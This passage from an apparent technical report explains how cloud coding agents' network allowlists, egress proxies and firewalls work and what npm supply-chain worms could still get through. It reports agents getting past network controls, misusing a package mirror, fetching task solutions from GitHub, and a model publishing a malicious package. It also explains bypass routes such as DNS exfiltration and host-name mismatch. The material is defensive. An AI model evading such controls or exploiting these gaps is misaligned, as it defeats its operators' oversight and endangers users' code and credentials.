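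HTTP methods are also only conventions. A server can delete a record or store a message when it receives a GET, and a server that an attacker controls can record every request, whatever its method. Limiting methods is therefore weak protection against an attacker who plans for it. Willison still called OpenAI's advice to limit them wise, and the limit interferes little with projects that only download packages.

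### What the defaults refuse

With the Codex preset on, or with the default settings of the other two products, an agent can install most packages but can't read most of the web, including blogs, news sites, Stack Overflow and the manuals of most libraries.

Agents can reach some documentation as a side effect of where each project keeps its downloads. All three lists allow nodejs.org, which hosts the Node.js manual, and pkg.go.dev, which hosts Go's package documentation. Python's official manual is on docs.python.org, but the only python.org host on any of the lists is the old address of the package index. The usual site for Rust library documentation, docs.rs, isn't on any list either. An agent can therefore install a Python or Rust package but can't look up this documentation. It can often read the package's source code instead, since that is now on the machine.

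Agents mostly can't reach third-party APIs under the default allowlists, so tests that call a payment company's test server fail until someone adds its host. In *Codex internet access not working*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, one user's tests couldn't reach the API of the trading service Alpaca, and another user still couldn't connect to `api.openai.com` after adding it to the preset by hand. These cases are weak evidence about the list, because a reply suggests that the test code had to be configured to use the proxy. Tests against a database on the agent's own machine aren't affected, because their traffic stays on that machine. Anthropic preinstalls two common databases, PostgreSQL and Redis.

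None of the lists include public testing services such as httpbin.org, which echo requests back so that developers can check them. Legitimate web client tests that rely on these services therefore fail.

A company's private registry is usually blocked by default. A registry on the company's own domain, like Contoso's, isn't on any default list. If the company uses a cloud provider's registry, access depends on the provider. Claude's Amazon wildcard covers CodeArtifact, Amazon's package service, so Claude can reach it, but the other two agents can't. Copilot's list includes `pkgs.dev.azure.com`, where Microsoft hosts private packages. Codex and Claude list `azure.com`, so each can reach that host only if its entry also matches subdomains. Google's current registry service uses `pkg.dev`, which isn't on any of the lists.

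Many packages download extra files from their own hosts. Prisma, a popular database library for JavaScript, gets compiled components from `binaries.prisma.sh`. Copilot and Claude allow that host but the Codex preset doesn't, so an install that works in the first two can fail in Codex. Only Copilot lists the download hosts for Playwright, which runs tests in a real browser, and PyTorch, a machine-learning library. Cypress, another browser-testing tool, downloads its program from `download.cypress.io`, which is missing from all three lists.

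The benchmark gives a rough idea of how often these gaps matter. Davidovich and colleagues checked the official solutions to 89 command-line tasks and found that 36 needed at least one outside host. These solutions used 30 domains, of which only nine were on the list adapted from Anthropic's. The other 21 included CRAN, Hugging Face and Debian's servers. Blocked hosts alone made only one task impossible, because the others could use an equivalent on an allowed host, such as conda-forge for R packages. These tasks are harder and more varied than routine repository work, so a typical web project would probably run into fewer gaps.

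Requests to an allowlisted host can still fail. Anthropic's default list includes `codeload.github.com`, from which GitHub serves repositories as archives, but Anthropic's GitHub proxy blocks archive downloads of any repository the user hasn't attached to the session, even a public one. Individual files from the same public repository still load from `raw.githubusercontent.com`, because requests to that host go through the ordinary allowlist.

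## How a proxy enforces the allowlist

Codex cloud and Claude Code on the web reach the internet through an egress proxy, a server that opens outside connections on behalf of the agent's machine and checks each one against the allowlist. Anthropic's proxy also limits how fast a session can send requests, to prevent abuse. Copilot's control, which GitHub calls a firewall, enforces similar rules about hosts and paths.

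### One download, step by step

Suppose the agent has changed the charting library from version 4.2 to 4.3, as in the earlier example, and now runs `npm install`. The new release is on `registry.npmjs.org`.

1. npm looks for the address of a proxy. By convention this is in an environment variable called `HTTPS_PROXY`, which the vendor sets on the machine.
2. npm connects to the proxy instead of the registry and sends the line `CONNECT registry.npmjs.org:443`. This requests a tunnel, a connection through the proxy to that host. Port 443 is the standard port for encrypted web traffic.
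3. The proxy compares `registry.npmjs.org` with the allowlist. If no entry matches, it returns HTTP status 403, "Forbidden", and the install fails.
4. If an entry matches, the proxy looks up the registry's IP address, connects to it and returns status 200. After that, it copies data in both directions.
5. npm sets up encryption with the registry through the tunnel, checks the registry's certificate and downloads the library.

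Each new host needs its own tunnel. If the library's install script then tries to fetch a compiled component from the maker's site, the download tool sends another `CONNECT` request, and the proxy checks that hostname too.

The proxy looks up host addresses, so a vendor can block DNS lookups from the agent's machine without breaking installs. DNS, the system that turns host names into addresses, can leak data. A program can put text in a host name under an attacker's domain, and a lookup for that name eventually carries the text to the attacker's DNS server.

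### Why a firewall has to back up the proxy

`HTTPS_PROXY` is only a convention. A program can ignore it, and an agent can clear it with one command. A firewall therefore has to block every outbound connection that doesn't go to the proxy, and it should run where the agent can't change it.

AI developers and researchers face the same problem when they train and test agents, and some have described their designs in more detail than the vendors have. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes training a model to work as a team of agents. The agents have root (administrator) access inside their sandbox and can rewrite almost any file there, so the researchers keep the network rules outside it, in the proxy and in a network policy in Kubernetes, the software that manages the sandboxes. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) presents SplitBench, a system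 for grading coding agents. The agent's environment has no direct route to the internet and sits on a private network with at most two exits, the proxy and a relay that carries requests to the model.

Some designs work even if a program ignores the proxy settings. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a component for each sandbox that processes all of the sandbox's network packets and passes on only permitted traffic. It sends this traffic through `CONNECT` tunnels to a cluster-wide service, which logs requests by sandbox.

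*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that confines programs on a developer's Linux computer without root access. When a program tries to connect to a host, the kernel passes the attempt to a supervising process, which checks the destination and makes the connection itself. The supervisor works from its own copy of the address, so another part of the program can't swap in a different one after the check. If a policy restricts only TCP ports, the kernel can enforce it without the supervisor.

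A proxy isn't enough by itself, as Codex's optional proxy for a user's own computer shows. In mid-2026, OpenAI left it off by default, and if a user turned on network access without it, commands could make unrestricted direct connections. If network access was off, turning on the proxy had no effect.

### What encryption hides from the proxy

A proxy that only copies data through a tunnel can read the host name and port and measure how much data passes and when. Encryption hides the path, method, headers and content. Host rules are easy to enforce because the host name arrives in plain text on the `CONNECT` line.

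A program could request a tunnel to an allowed site and then ask the server for a different one, because large hosting companies serve many sites from the same addresses. Wang and Zheng cite this sharing as a reason that rules about addresses and ports aren't enough. SplitBench's proxy reads the start of the encrypted connection, where a program normally gives the site's name in plain text, and refuses the connection if that name points to a different host from the one requested.

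Houlamy and colleagues slightly overstate the protection when they conclude that an allowed name "cannot hide another destination". The program repeats the site's name inside the encrypted request, and the proxy can't check that copy without decrypting it. Many hosting companies reject requests in which the two names differ, but this protection depends on the hosting company.

To enforce rules about paths or methods, the proxy has to decrypt the traffic, a technique called TLS interception (TLS is the standard encryption for web traffic). In the npm example, the proxy answers npm in place of the registry, using a certificate it has just made for `registry.npmjs.org`. npm would normally reject this certificate because no certificate authority it trusts has signed it, so the operator installs its own certificate authority on the machine in advance. The proxy can then read a request such as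 `GET /charts/-/charts-4.3.0.tgz`, check it against the rules and send it to the real registry over a second encrypted connection.

The drawback is that the proxy can now read everything in the request, including passwords. Sandlock inspects HTTPS traffic only if the user opts in, because the sandboxed program has to trust the extra certificate authority. Otherwise, only rules about destinations apply to HTTPS traffic. SplitBench's proxy doesn't decrypt traffic, so allowing a domain allows everything the service offers. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that checking individual requests would narrow this gap but require the proxy to inspect encrypted traffic.

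Zarov and colleagues chose path rules despite their drawbacks. In one audit of bug-fixing tasks, 24 of 66 sessions had fetched the project's repository or the pull request's diff from GitHub. These sessions scored 0.58 on average, compared with 0.05 for the others. The team couldn't always cut off the network, because setup clones repositories and installs dependencies. A path rule can block just the repository that contains the answer, while a host rule would have to block all of GitHub.

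Their policies are ordered lists of rules that allow or deny hosts, paths and methods, followed by presets for common registries. Requests that match nothing in the list are refused. A deny rule has to come before the preset that would otherwise allow the request. In OpenAI's local proxy, the order doesn't matter because a deny rule always overrides an allow rule. This prevents ordering mistakes, but a user can't deny a whole domain and then allow one host within it.

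The cloud vendors must also decrypt some traffic. Codex cloud can be set to refuse POST requests, Copilot accepts allowlist entries limited to one path, and Claude Code on the web can add an API key to a request. These features work on HTTPS traffic only if the vendor's software handles the request in decrypted form.

### Names that lead to internal addresses

The owner of a domain can point its names at any IP address, including one inside someone else's network. Private addresses, such as those starting with 10, belong to internal systems. Large cloud providers run a metadata service at 169.254.169.254, which can give login credentials to a program on the machine. If a proxy connects to such addresses for the agent, it may let the agent reach systems that it couldn't reach directly.

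A proxy therefore needs to check the address as well as the name. SplitBench's proxy refuses an allowed name if it resolves to an internal address. OpenAI's local proxy does the same, and also refuses a name if the lookup fails or times out. By default it blocks the computer's own address, private addresses and the link-local range, which includes the metadata address. A user can add an exception for one exact address, but not with a wildcard rule.

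An attacker may still be able to get past the proxy's address check with DNS rebinding, in which the attacker's DNS server gives a harmless public address when the proxy checks the name and an internal one moments later, when the proxy connects. The proxy can defend against this by looking up the name once and connecting to the address that passed the check. OpenAI says its local check reduces the risk but doesn't eliminate it, and advises users who expect hostile DNS to add controls at a lower layer.

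Sandlock looks up each host once, when the sandbox starts, and uses that address for the whole run. This prevents rebinding, but it also rules out wildcard entries, because `*.pythonhosted.org` has no fixed set of addresses. Long sessions could also lose access to a host that changes its address, as large sites often do. OpenAI suggests refreshing the addresses in its sample Codex container firewall as DNS records expire.

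Rebinding is probably a minor risk under the default allowlists, since an attacker would need to control the DNS records of an allowed host such as `registry.npmjs.org`. It matters more when a user allows every host. SplitBench also has firewall rules on the machine that runs the system, which stop the proxy from reaching that machine or any private address even if the proxy's own checks fail or an attacker has taken it over.

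Blocking private addresses can also interfere with ordinary work. If a company's registry, such as `packages.contoso.corp`, has a private address, Codex's local proxy refuses the connection even when the user has allowed the name. The user has to allow either the exact address or all local and private destinations.

### Refusing quickly and changing the rules

If a firewall silently discards a forbidden connection, the program waits for a reply that never comes. According to Anthropic, Claude Code waits two minutes for a command by default, then moves it to the background, where it can run for up to 30 more minutes, so one blocked host could waste a lot of an agent's time. The proxy that Zarov and colleagues built returns a 403 error that gives the reason, so tools fail at once. Reflection's component can also reject a connection in a way that programs recognise as an ordinary network error.

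A 403 from a proxy is ambiguous without an explanation, because websites return the same code when a visitor lacks permission. Anthropic's GitHub proxy explains in its 403 response that GitHub access to the repository isn't enabled for the session, so the agent can tell that retrying won't help. An explanation helps only if the tool shows it to the agent, and many tools report only the status code when a proxy refuses a `CONNECT` request. A proxy that decrypts the traffic can send the reason as if it were an ordinary response from the site, which the agent is more likely to read.

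Zarov and colleagues' proxy also has an audit mode that logs what a policy would refuse without blocking anything. This would help a team moving from open access to an allowlist, since OpenAI warns that finding the right domains may take trial and error.

A proxy that doesn't decrypt traffic checks a host only when a tunnel opens, so a tunnel opened during setup could remain usable after the rules tighten. When Zarov and colleagues switch a sandbox to the agent's policy, the proxy closes every connection opened during setup before the agent runs its first command. In Claude Code on the web, a change to the network setting applies to existing sessions within about a minute, according to Anthropic.

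Sandlock lets the application that runs the sandbox tighten the rules at any point. For example, it can allow network access while `npm install` runs and withdraw it when the test runner starts. Wang and Zheng warn that a hostile program can change its name to avoid recognition, so they use program names only as a signal for tightening the rules and rely on the enforced rules to contain the program.

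### Credentials added outside the machine

A proxy that handles decrypted requests can change them as well as check them, so an agent can use a password or token that never enters its machine.

In Claude Code on the web, the git program on the machine has a limited credential, which Anthropic's GitHub proxy verifies and replaces with the user's real token. For `gh`, GitHub's command-line tool, the variable that normally contains the token holds the text `proxy-injected`, and the proxy substitutes the real token in outgoing requests. An agent that follows an injected instruction to print the token can print only this placeholder. A user who sets their own `GH_TOKEN` in the environment loses this protection, because that token enters the machine unchanged.

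The GitHub proxy also limits what the agent can do with the user's token. It refuses to delete branches or push tags, and it serves API requests only for repositories attached to the session. It doesn't limit which branches the agent can update, so a user who wants to protect the main branch has to do so on GitHub.

It also rejects every request to GitHub's GraphQL interface, even if the user supplies a token, so `gh pr` and `gh issue` fail. The agent has to use Anthropic's built-in GitHub tools or GitHub's older REST interface. Anthropic doesn't explain the restriction, but the reason may be that it is harder to check which repositories a GraphQL request affects. A REST request normally names the repository in its URL, whereas GraphQL requests all go to one URL with the query in the body.

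Network secrets do the same for other services. Anthropic never attaches them to requests for the main public package registries or its own API. Requests leave from Anthropic's network, so the service must accept connections from the internet. If two secrets cover overlapping but not identical sets of hosts, the proxy sends only one of them, and the settings page doesn't flag the conflict.

The agent can't copy a network secret off the machine but can still use it. An injected instruction could make the agent delete records through the service if the key allows that. A secret also applies to every session in its environment, whoever started it, so in a shared environment every colleague's agent can use it. Users should therefore choose a key with as few permissions as possible.

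SplitBench's relay adds the model provider's credentials outside the agent's environment in the same way. By default it forwards only requests for the model to generate output. Houlamy and colleagues point out that an agent could otherwise use the provider's interface to get around the policy, either by storing files on a shared account for a later run to collect or by using the provider's web search, whose traffic never passes through the proxy.

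### Traffic that the allowlist doesn't cover

In autumn 2026, Anthropic listed GitHub operations, MCP connectors and the hosts of network secrets as traffic that doesn't go through a session's allowlist at any access level, including None. MCP connectors link the agent to services such as chat or issue trackers, and their traffic goes through Anthropic's servers. An agent with no general network access could therefore still send source code to a connected chat channel if the connector can post messages. Anthropic advises users to turn off connectors they don't need.

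Storing a network secret for a service also allows the agent to contact that service's hosts, whatever the access level. Claude Code sends its telemetry export directly, so the export bypasses the proxy that adds secrets.

In August 2026, GitHub's firewall for Copilot covered only processes that the agent started through its Bash tool, which left out MCP servers and setup steps. If a repository configured an MCP server that could fetch web pages, that server could open a site that the firewall would block for `curl`. A proxy outside the machine can't easily tell which process opened a connection, so at least part of Copilot's firewall presumably runs on the agent's own machine, where it would be more exposed to tampering than a proxy elsewhere.

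GitHub warns that the firewall isn't a comprehensive security solution, in part because of these exemptions and because it works only inside GitHub's Actions environment. Houlamy and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests got past the network controls there in July 2026.

Search tools can also bring in outside text while the agent's commands have no network access. On a user's own computer, Codex by default searches an index of web results that OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. OpenAI says this reduces exposure to prompt injection but still advises users to treat the results as untrusted.

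### Tools that fail behind a proxy

Some requests fail even though the host is on the allowlist. The error message often shows whether the allowlist or the tool caused the failure, but the causes below are only the most likely ones.

| What the tool reports | Likely cause | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| 403 from the proxy | The host isn't on the allowlist | Adding the host |
| "Network unreachable" or a timeout | The tool tried to connect directly | Setting the tool to use the proxy |
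| Certificate error | The tool doesn't recognise the proxy's certificate authority | Adding the authority to the tool's own list |
| 403 saying that GitHub access isn't enabled | The repository isn't attached to the Claude session | Attaching the repository |

Node.js often causes trouble because its built-in `fetch` doesn't read the proxy variables by default. It looks up the host's address and tries to connect directly, and the firewall blocks the connection. The failed tests in *Codex internet access not working* fit this pattern, because the error was `ENETUNREACH` ("network unreachable") followed by an IP address. Recent Node versions read the proxy variables if the user sets `NODE_USE_ENV_PROXY=1`.

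This doesn't explain everything in the thread. The user who couldn't reach `api.openai.com` had configured Node to use the proxy, and `curl` failed too, although it normally reads the proxy variables. The user suspected a fault in Codex, which nobody in the thread confirmed or ruled out.

Claude Code on the web comes with Bun, an alternative to Node.js with its own package manager, but Anthropic warns that Bun has trouble fetching packages through the proxy. A project could often install its packages with npm instead, though npm doesn't read Bun's lockfile and might choose different versions.

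Interception causes certificate errors in tools that keep their own list of trusted authorities. Reflection added its certificate authority to the system's list and to the lists of certain language runtimes, and configured common package managers to use it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says some applications still need extra work. Programs with strict certificate pinning accept only particular certificates, so they can't work with interception.

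Other programs don't use HTTP. The `ping` command, which tests whether a host responds, uses a protocol that an HTTP proxy doesn't carry. In *Codex: ping: connect: Network is unreachable*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, a user with permissive network settings couldn't ping google.com and wondered whether Codex had internet access only during setup. Another user suggested trying `curl` instead. Database clients and SSH have similar problems unless they can request a tunnel and the proxy allows the port.

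## What an allowed registry still lets through

Even a perfectly enforced allowlist that includes npm or PyPI lets through malicious releases along with sound ones, because they come from the same host. PromptArmor lists npm's hosts first among the domains people commonly allow for their agents, and warns about them.

In typosquatting, an attacker publishes a package whose name resembles a popular one and waits for somebody to install it by mistake. Help Net Security's *Self-spreading npm malware targets developers in new supply chain attack* (2026) describes 19 such packages on npm, some of which imitated AI coding tools such as Claude Code. They kept the originals' behaviour, so a project's tests would probably have passed with them installed.

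Attackers can also take over a maintainer's account or release process and publish a malicious version of a package that people already trust. An agent can then install it without making any mistake.

A malicious package on an allowed registry can pass a check of who built it. In May 2026, attackers hijacked the release process of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, and published 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. The Hacker News' *Mini Shai-Hulud Worm Compromises TanStack, Mistral AI, Guardrails AI & More Packages* (2026) reports that these versions carried valid provenance, a signed record of a package's source and build process. The record was accurate because TanStack's own pipeline had built them.

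### From the install to the first connection

`npm ci` installs the versions in the lockfile, so a project doesn't pick up a hostile release the moment an attacker publishes it. The danger comes when someone changes the lockfile, which agents routinely do. If the agent asks for version 4.3 of the charting library, the manifest accepts any later 4.x release, and an attacker has just published 4.3.1, npm will choose 4.3.1. It will also pick fresh versions of any packages that the new release needs and the old one didn't.

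The install then goes as follows.

1. npm downloads the release from the registry. The proxy allows the request, as it would for a sound release.
2. npm runs the release's install script, which can read files, environment variables and stored passwords on the machine. This needs no connection, so the allowlist plays no part.
3. The script opens a connection of its own, to fetch more code or to send out what it found. The proxy checks the host and refuses it if no entry matches.

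So the list mostly helps with that last connection, and only if the attacker uses a host that isn't on it.

A malicious package can run its code even if the install fails. In a November 2025 attack, the malicious script ran at `preinstall`, a stage before the package's normal installation. Unit 42 (2025), the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, says this dramatically widened the attack's reach. An agent could see an install end in a 403 error from a blocked host after the malicious code had already run.

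npm can skip install scripts if the user adds `--ignore-scripts`. This breaks packages that need to compile a component, and a package's code still runs when the project's tests load it. The fake utilities that Help Net Security describes started work when a developer's code imported them.

An allowlist can also help during the download if a release depends on something outside the registry. The TanStack releases added an optional dependency that npm fetched from GitHub, and a script in that dependency started the malware. All three default lists allow GitHub. Anthropic's GitHub proxy refuses source archives from repositories the user hasn't attached to the session, which might have stopped this attack. But in the same campaign, the attackers gave Mistral AI's packages an ordinary `preinstall` script, which didn't need a dependency from GitHub.

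### The Shai-Hulud worm and the default lists

Shai-Hulud, a worm that copied itself from one victim to the next, spread through npm in September 2025. It compromised over 500 packages, according to *Widespread Supply Chain Compromise Impacting npm Ecosystem* (2025), an alert from CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The worm searched each machine for GitHub tokens and for keys to Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds.

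New Zealand's NCSC reports in *Widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) that the worm sent the credentials to an endpoint the attacker controlled and uploaded them to a public GitHub repository named Shai-Hulud. It then logged in to npm as the compromised developer to spread further. OffSeq's *"Shai-Hulud" Worm Compromises npm Ecosystem in Supply Chain Attack* lists an address on webhook.site, a public service that records any request sent to it, so the endpoint was probably there.

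A new version, Shai-Hulud 2.0, appeared in November. Datadog's *The Shai-Hulud 2.0 npm worm* (2025) counts 796 infected packages with a combined total of more than 20 million weekly downloads. According to Microsoft, the worm's script installed Bun, an alternative to Node.js, if it was missing. The malware then downloaded the Actions Runner, GitHub's program for running automated jobs on a machine, and set up a new GitHub repository and a runner.

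This version put stolen credentials in public GitHub repositories. Unit 42 found over 25,000 malicious repositories across about 350 users.

The table compares these connections with Copilot's recommended list, Codex's "Common dependencies" preset and Claude Code's default list. It assumes that the worm got Bun from the usual installer and that a Codex entry covers subdomains.

| What the worm did | Destination | Result under the lists |
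|---|---|---|
| Arrived as an infected package | npm | All three allow it |
| Sent credentials to the attacker's endpoint (September) | webhook.site | All three refuse it |
| Uploaded credentials to public repositories | GitHub | All three allow the host, but Anthropic's GitHub proxy probably refuses the request |
| Installed Bun (November) | bun.sh | Copilot allows it, Codex refuses it, and Claude's machine already has Bun |
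| Downloaded the Actions Runner (November) | GitHub | All three allow the host |
| Published infected packages | npm | All three allow the host |

In September, a default allowlist would have blocked one of the two routes the worm used to send out credentials. In November, the worm sent everything to GitHub. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the November version replicated without a central command server, so there was no such server for an allowlist to block.

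Blocking the Bun download might have stopped the November payload on a machine that didn't already have Bun, but only by luck. Ordinary projects use Bun too, so GitHub allows `bun.sh` for Copilot.

The credentials on the machine matter at least as much as the allowlist. The worm needed a working GitHub token to create a repository and access to a maintainer's npm account to publish packages. In Claude Code on the web, it would normally have found only a placeholder token, and Anthropic's GitHub proxy would probably have refused requests for a newly created repository. Codex's optional restriction to read-only requests would block both creating the repository and publishing packages. An agent rarely needs to publish packages, so a team can usually keep npm publishing tokens off its machine.

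Blocking the worm could also cause damage. Shai-Hulud 2.0 had a fallback that shredded files in the user's home directory if it could neither spread nor send out its data. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cautions that the evidence doesn't show that every infection ran this fallback. New Zealand's NCSC says in *New wave of widespread supply chain compromise impacting npm ecosystem* (2025) that the trigger was losing access to the malware's infrastructure, which a strict firewall causes. The fallback would mostly destroy unpushed work on a cloud agent's machine, but it could do much more damage on a developer's laptop.

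### How later attacks used GitHub

Attackers in 2026 gave their malware several ways to send data out. The TanStack malware sent stolen data to `filev2.getsession.org`, which belongs to a private messaging service. The Hacker News says the attackers chose that domain because companies were unlikely to block it. A default-deny list would still block it unless the domain had been explicitly allowed.

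As a fallback, the malware used stolen tokens to reach GitHub through the GraphQL interface. All three lists allow GitHub, although Anthropic's proxy rejects every GraphQL request.

The fake npm utilities from February 2026 tried three routes in order: a server on Cloudflare's hosting service, uploads to private GitHub repositories, and data hidden in DNS lookups. A default list would block the Cloudflare address and allow GitHub. The DNS route would depend on whether the vendor lets the agent's machine make its own lookups.

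These attacks continued through the year. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop reached more than 400 npm packages with over two billion monthly installs (Muncaster, 2026, *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs*). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, puts the count at over 1,300, based on research by the security company Aikido. It isn't clear why the counts differ, but they may have been made at different times.

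The packages included `file-entry-cache`, which ESLint, a very common JavaScript code checker, installs as a dependency. Many developers and their agents have this package without having chosen it.

*Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes the same loop in several of the year's attacks. A poisoned package steals publishing credentials and uses them to poison every package those credentials can publish. The install finishes cleanly, so most developers never notice. An unattended agent would have even less reason to stop, because its goal is a clean install and passing tests.

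### Allowed services that accept uploads

A host name identifies a service, but not whose account a request will reach. GitHub, for example, keeps the user's project and an attacker's repository on the same hosts. The same applies to GitLab, container registries, and cloud storage covered by a broad wildcard. An agent that can download from these services can often upload to them too, if it has an account there or malicious code supplies one.

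Package registries are writable too, since anyone can publish to npm or PyPI. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its model had published a malicious package to PyPI during a misconfigured security test and that the package had run on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency.

A vendor could solve this by writing rules about accounts instead of hosts, as Anthropic does in its GitHub proxy. This requires reading decrypted requests and understanding how the service organises its data. That is practical for GitHub because every session uses it, but it would take far more work for the many other hosts on a default list that accept uploads. Codex gets some of the same protection more crudely by limiting HTTP methods.

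An agent also needs one upload route, the branch it pushes to GitHub. Malicious code on the machine can change the project's files, and the agent may then commit those changes along with its own work. The February malware looked for repositories on the victim's machine, added a malicious package to them and pushed the changes using the victim's account.

The TanStack malware added two GitHub Actions workflows that collected a repository's secrets and sent them to an outside server. Such a workflow would run on GitHub's machines, where the agent's allowlist doesn't apply. The malware also installed Claude Code hooks that reran it each time the tool started. Anthropic's cloud sessions run hooks stored in a repository too, so a hostile hook added there could run in later sessions. Workflow files, hooks and dependency lists are therefore the parts of an agent's pull request that most need careful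 review.

### An internal mirror as the only source

Teams can narrow what an allowed registry delivers in several ways, and each leaves something open.

| Measure | What it removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Internal mirror with approved packages only | Unapproved packages, and direct contact with public registries | Hostile releases that someone approved, and flaws in the mirror |
| Dated registry snapshot | Every release after the chosen date | Hostile releases from before that date |
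| Minimum release age | Releases too new for others to have examined | Attacks that go unnoticed for longer than the wait |
| Path rules | Packages outside the allowed paths | Hostile releases of allowed packages |
| No network in the agent phase | Downloads and uploads by the agent's commands | Anything installed during setup |

A registry mirror is an organisation's own copy of a public registry, or a gateway to one. If it fetches whatever a developer asks for, a hostile release still gets through, although the company gains a log and a single place to block the release. If it holds only approved packages, the agent can't install anything else.

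Such a mirror protects the agent only if the agent can't bypass it, so the team also has to switch off the vendor's default list. For Claude Code on the web, Anthropic says to keep the environment at Limited, enter the mirror's host under "Allowed domains" and clear the "Allow package managers" checkbox to exclude the default list. In Codex, the team turns internet access on, chooses the None preset and adds the mirror's domain.

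GitHub lets an organisation's administrators turn off Copilot's recommended allowlist for every repository and stop repositories from adding their own entries. GitHub's example of an entry to add is an internal package registry.

Copilot's version is easier to enforce across a company because Anthropic has no organisation-wide allowlist that applies to members' personal environments. An owner can create a shared environment with the right list, but a member's own environment may still use the default list.

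Even with a mirror of approved packages, Codex's setup scripts and Copilot's setup steps can install from public npm because they run outside the allowlist. GitHub stays reachable in both Copilot and Claude Code, so a worm approved into the mirror by mistake could still try to send data there.

Someone also has to configure the package manager to use the mirror. npm contacts its public registry unless the project or machine specifies another, and that request fails when the default allowlist is off. The mirror must also accept connections from the vendor's cloud, and registries inside company networks often don't.

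Reflection's sandboxes avoid the configuration problem. The *Beam Model Technical Report* says the network policy can route package-registry requests to an internal mirror, so the agent can presumably run an ordinary `npm install` and receive the mirror's copy. A shared service caches the responses, though Reflection says some traffic still reaches outside services. In their network documentation, GitHub, OpenAI and Anthropic don't describe a similar way to redirect requests.

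The mirror is one more service the agent can reach, and it may have its own flaws. Houlamy and colleagues report that agents in OpenAI's internal tests misused a package mirror they were allowed to use. A rule about destinations couldn't prevent that misuse.

### Dated snapshots and waiting periods

A dated registry snapshot contains the packages as they were on a chosen day. Reflection's policy can send requests to selected snapshots as well as to mirrors. A malicious release published today can't reach an agent that uses last month's snapshot. Snapshots also give every run the same versions, which makes results easier to reproduce.

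Unlike a lockfile, a snapshot limits which packages and versions an agent can choose when it adds or upgrades a dependency. If a charting library's 4.3 release came out last week and the snapshot is a month old, an upgrade to 4.3 fails because the snapshot doesn't include it.

A snapshot taken on November 24, 2025 could include packages infected with Shai-Hulud 2.0, and would keep serving them after npm had removed them. Whoever runs the snapshot has to delete known bad releases from it and move its date forward often enough to pick up security fixes.

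A minimum release age is a rolling version of the same idea. The package manager or mirror refuses any release younger than, say, seven days. *Dune-Inspired Malware Creating Supply Chain Havoc* quotes advice to set an "incubation period" and lock in trusted versions, so the wider community has time to find a malicious package before it is installed. It also recommends strong network controls as a last safeguard.

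The timeline of Shai-Hulud 2.0 gives this advice some support. Datadog says the community identified the worm on November 24, and Datadog and New Zealand's NCSC published warnings the next day. If the infected releases were only a day or two old, a seven-day wait would have kept them out. But Unit 42 says the first reports came in early November, so some infected releases may have been older. These dates don't show how long each release went unnoticed, which a team would need to know to choose a good waiting period.

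Attackers can also use delays. The February malware delayed its second stage by 48 to 96 hours, so anyone who watched the package only on its first day would have missed that stage. But the first stage sent out cryptocurrency wallet keys within seconds.

The malware skipped the delay if it found signs of an automated build service, including GitHub Actions. Copilot runs on GitHub Actions, so its machine would probably have received the second stage at once. On other cloud agents, many sessions would have ended before the delay was over.

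A waiting period also delays urgent security fixes, so a team needs a way to exempt a particular release. It relies on an automated scanner or an early user to find any problem with the release first.

The rule works better on a mirror or proxy than in the package manager's settings. pnpm can require a minimum release age, and npm can ignore releases published after a given date. But an agent with a terminal can often change these settings or override them with a command-line option, and it has a reason to when it is trying to complete an upgrade.

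### Path rules and an offline agent

Registries generally put the package's name in the URL, so a path rule can allow some packages and block the rest if the proxy decrypts the traffic. This would stop an agent from installing a typosquatted package, because the fake name wouldn't match. It wouldn't stop a malicious release of an allowed package unless the rule also fixed the version.

Path rules are hard to use for a whole public registry because a JavaScript project can have hundreds of indirect dependencies, and an upgrade may add more. Path rules work better for a private registry where each team has its own folder, as in GitHub's Contoso example.

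Zarov and colleagues tried to keep agents from downloading the finished solution to a programming task, and found that blocking particular paths on a registry is harder than it looks. For Go tasks, the public module service offers any later commit of a project as an installable version, including the commit that contains the fix. Copies of the project under other owners' names carry the same version tags. The team therefore had to write deny rules for the project's own module paths and for every copy.

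For machine-learning tasks, they allowed PyPI and model downloads but refused datasets from Hugging Face. They concluded that a policy has to fit the task as well as the host, because a registry can also supply the answer to the task. Security teams face a similar problem if they try to block known bad packages by path, since an attacker can publish the same code under a new name. An allowlist of paths avoids this, but someone has to maintain it.

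Turning off the network in the agent phase removes more risk than any of the other measures, because the agent's commands can't download a hostile release or send anything out. But a package installed during setup is still on the machine, and its code runs when the agent runs the tests. Although that code can't reach the network, it can alter the files that go into the pull request.

An offline agent therefore benefits from a mirror too, if the setup script installs from it. The mirror reduces the chance that setup brings in malicious code, and the lack of network access limits what the agent can leak afterwards. But an offline agent can't install anything new, so a team whose agents mostly upgrade dependencies would do better with a mirror that stays reachable and enforces a waiting period.

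## What gets blocked in practice and what it costs

The best evidence on how often agents hit a blocked host, and how much this hinders them, comes from Boundary-Bench, a laboratory benchmark for which Davidovich and colleagues adapted Anthropic's default allowlist. There is much less evidence from real repositories, even though GitHub's products log the requests they block.

Boundary-Bench adds security rules to Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks such as compiling an old program or training a small model. An automatic check decides whether each attempt passes. Boundary-Bench tested 12 models, each paired with a harness, the program that lets the model run commands. OpenAI's models ran in Codex, Anthropic's in Claude Code, Grok 4.5 in xAI's Grok Build, and the other four in a general harness called Terminus-2. Each pair tried every task three times under each of three policies.

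- **Control:** the agent has administrator (root) rights, can reach any host and can write anywhere on the machine.
- **Non-root:** the agent runs as an ordinary user, but the network and files stay open.
- **Strictest policy:** the agent can reach only the hosts on the adapted list, most of the disk is read-only, and the limits on its rights are tighter. The researchers call this level "NIST-derived high", after the US standards body whose catalogue of security controls they drew on.

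The tests ran the command-line versions of the tools in rented sandboxes, so the results apply to the policies, not to Codex cloud or Claude Code on the web. Nobody told the agents about the rules, and a request to a blocked host returned a 403 error with no explanation.

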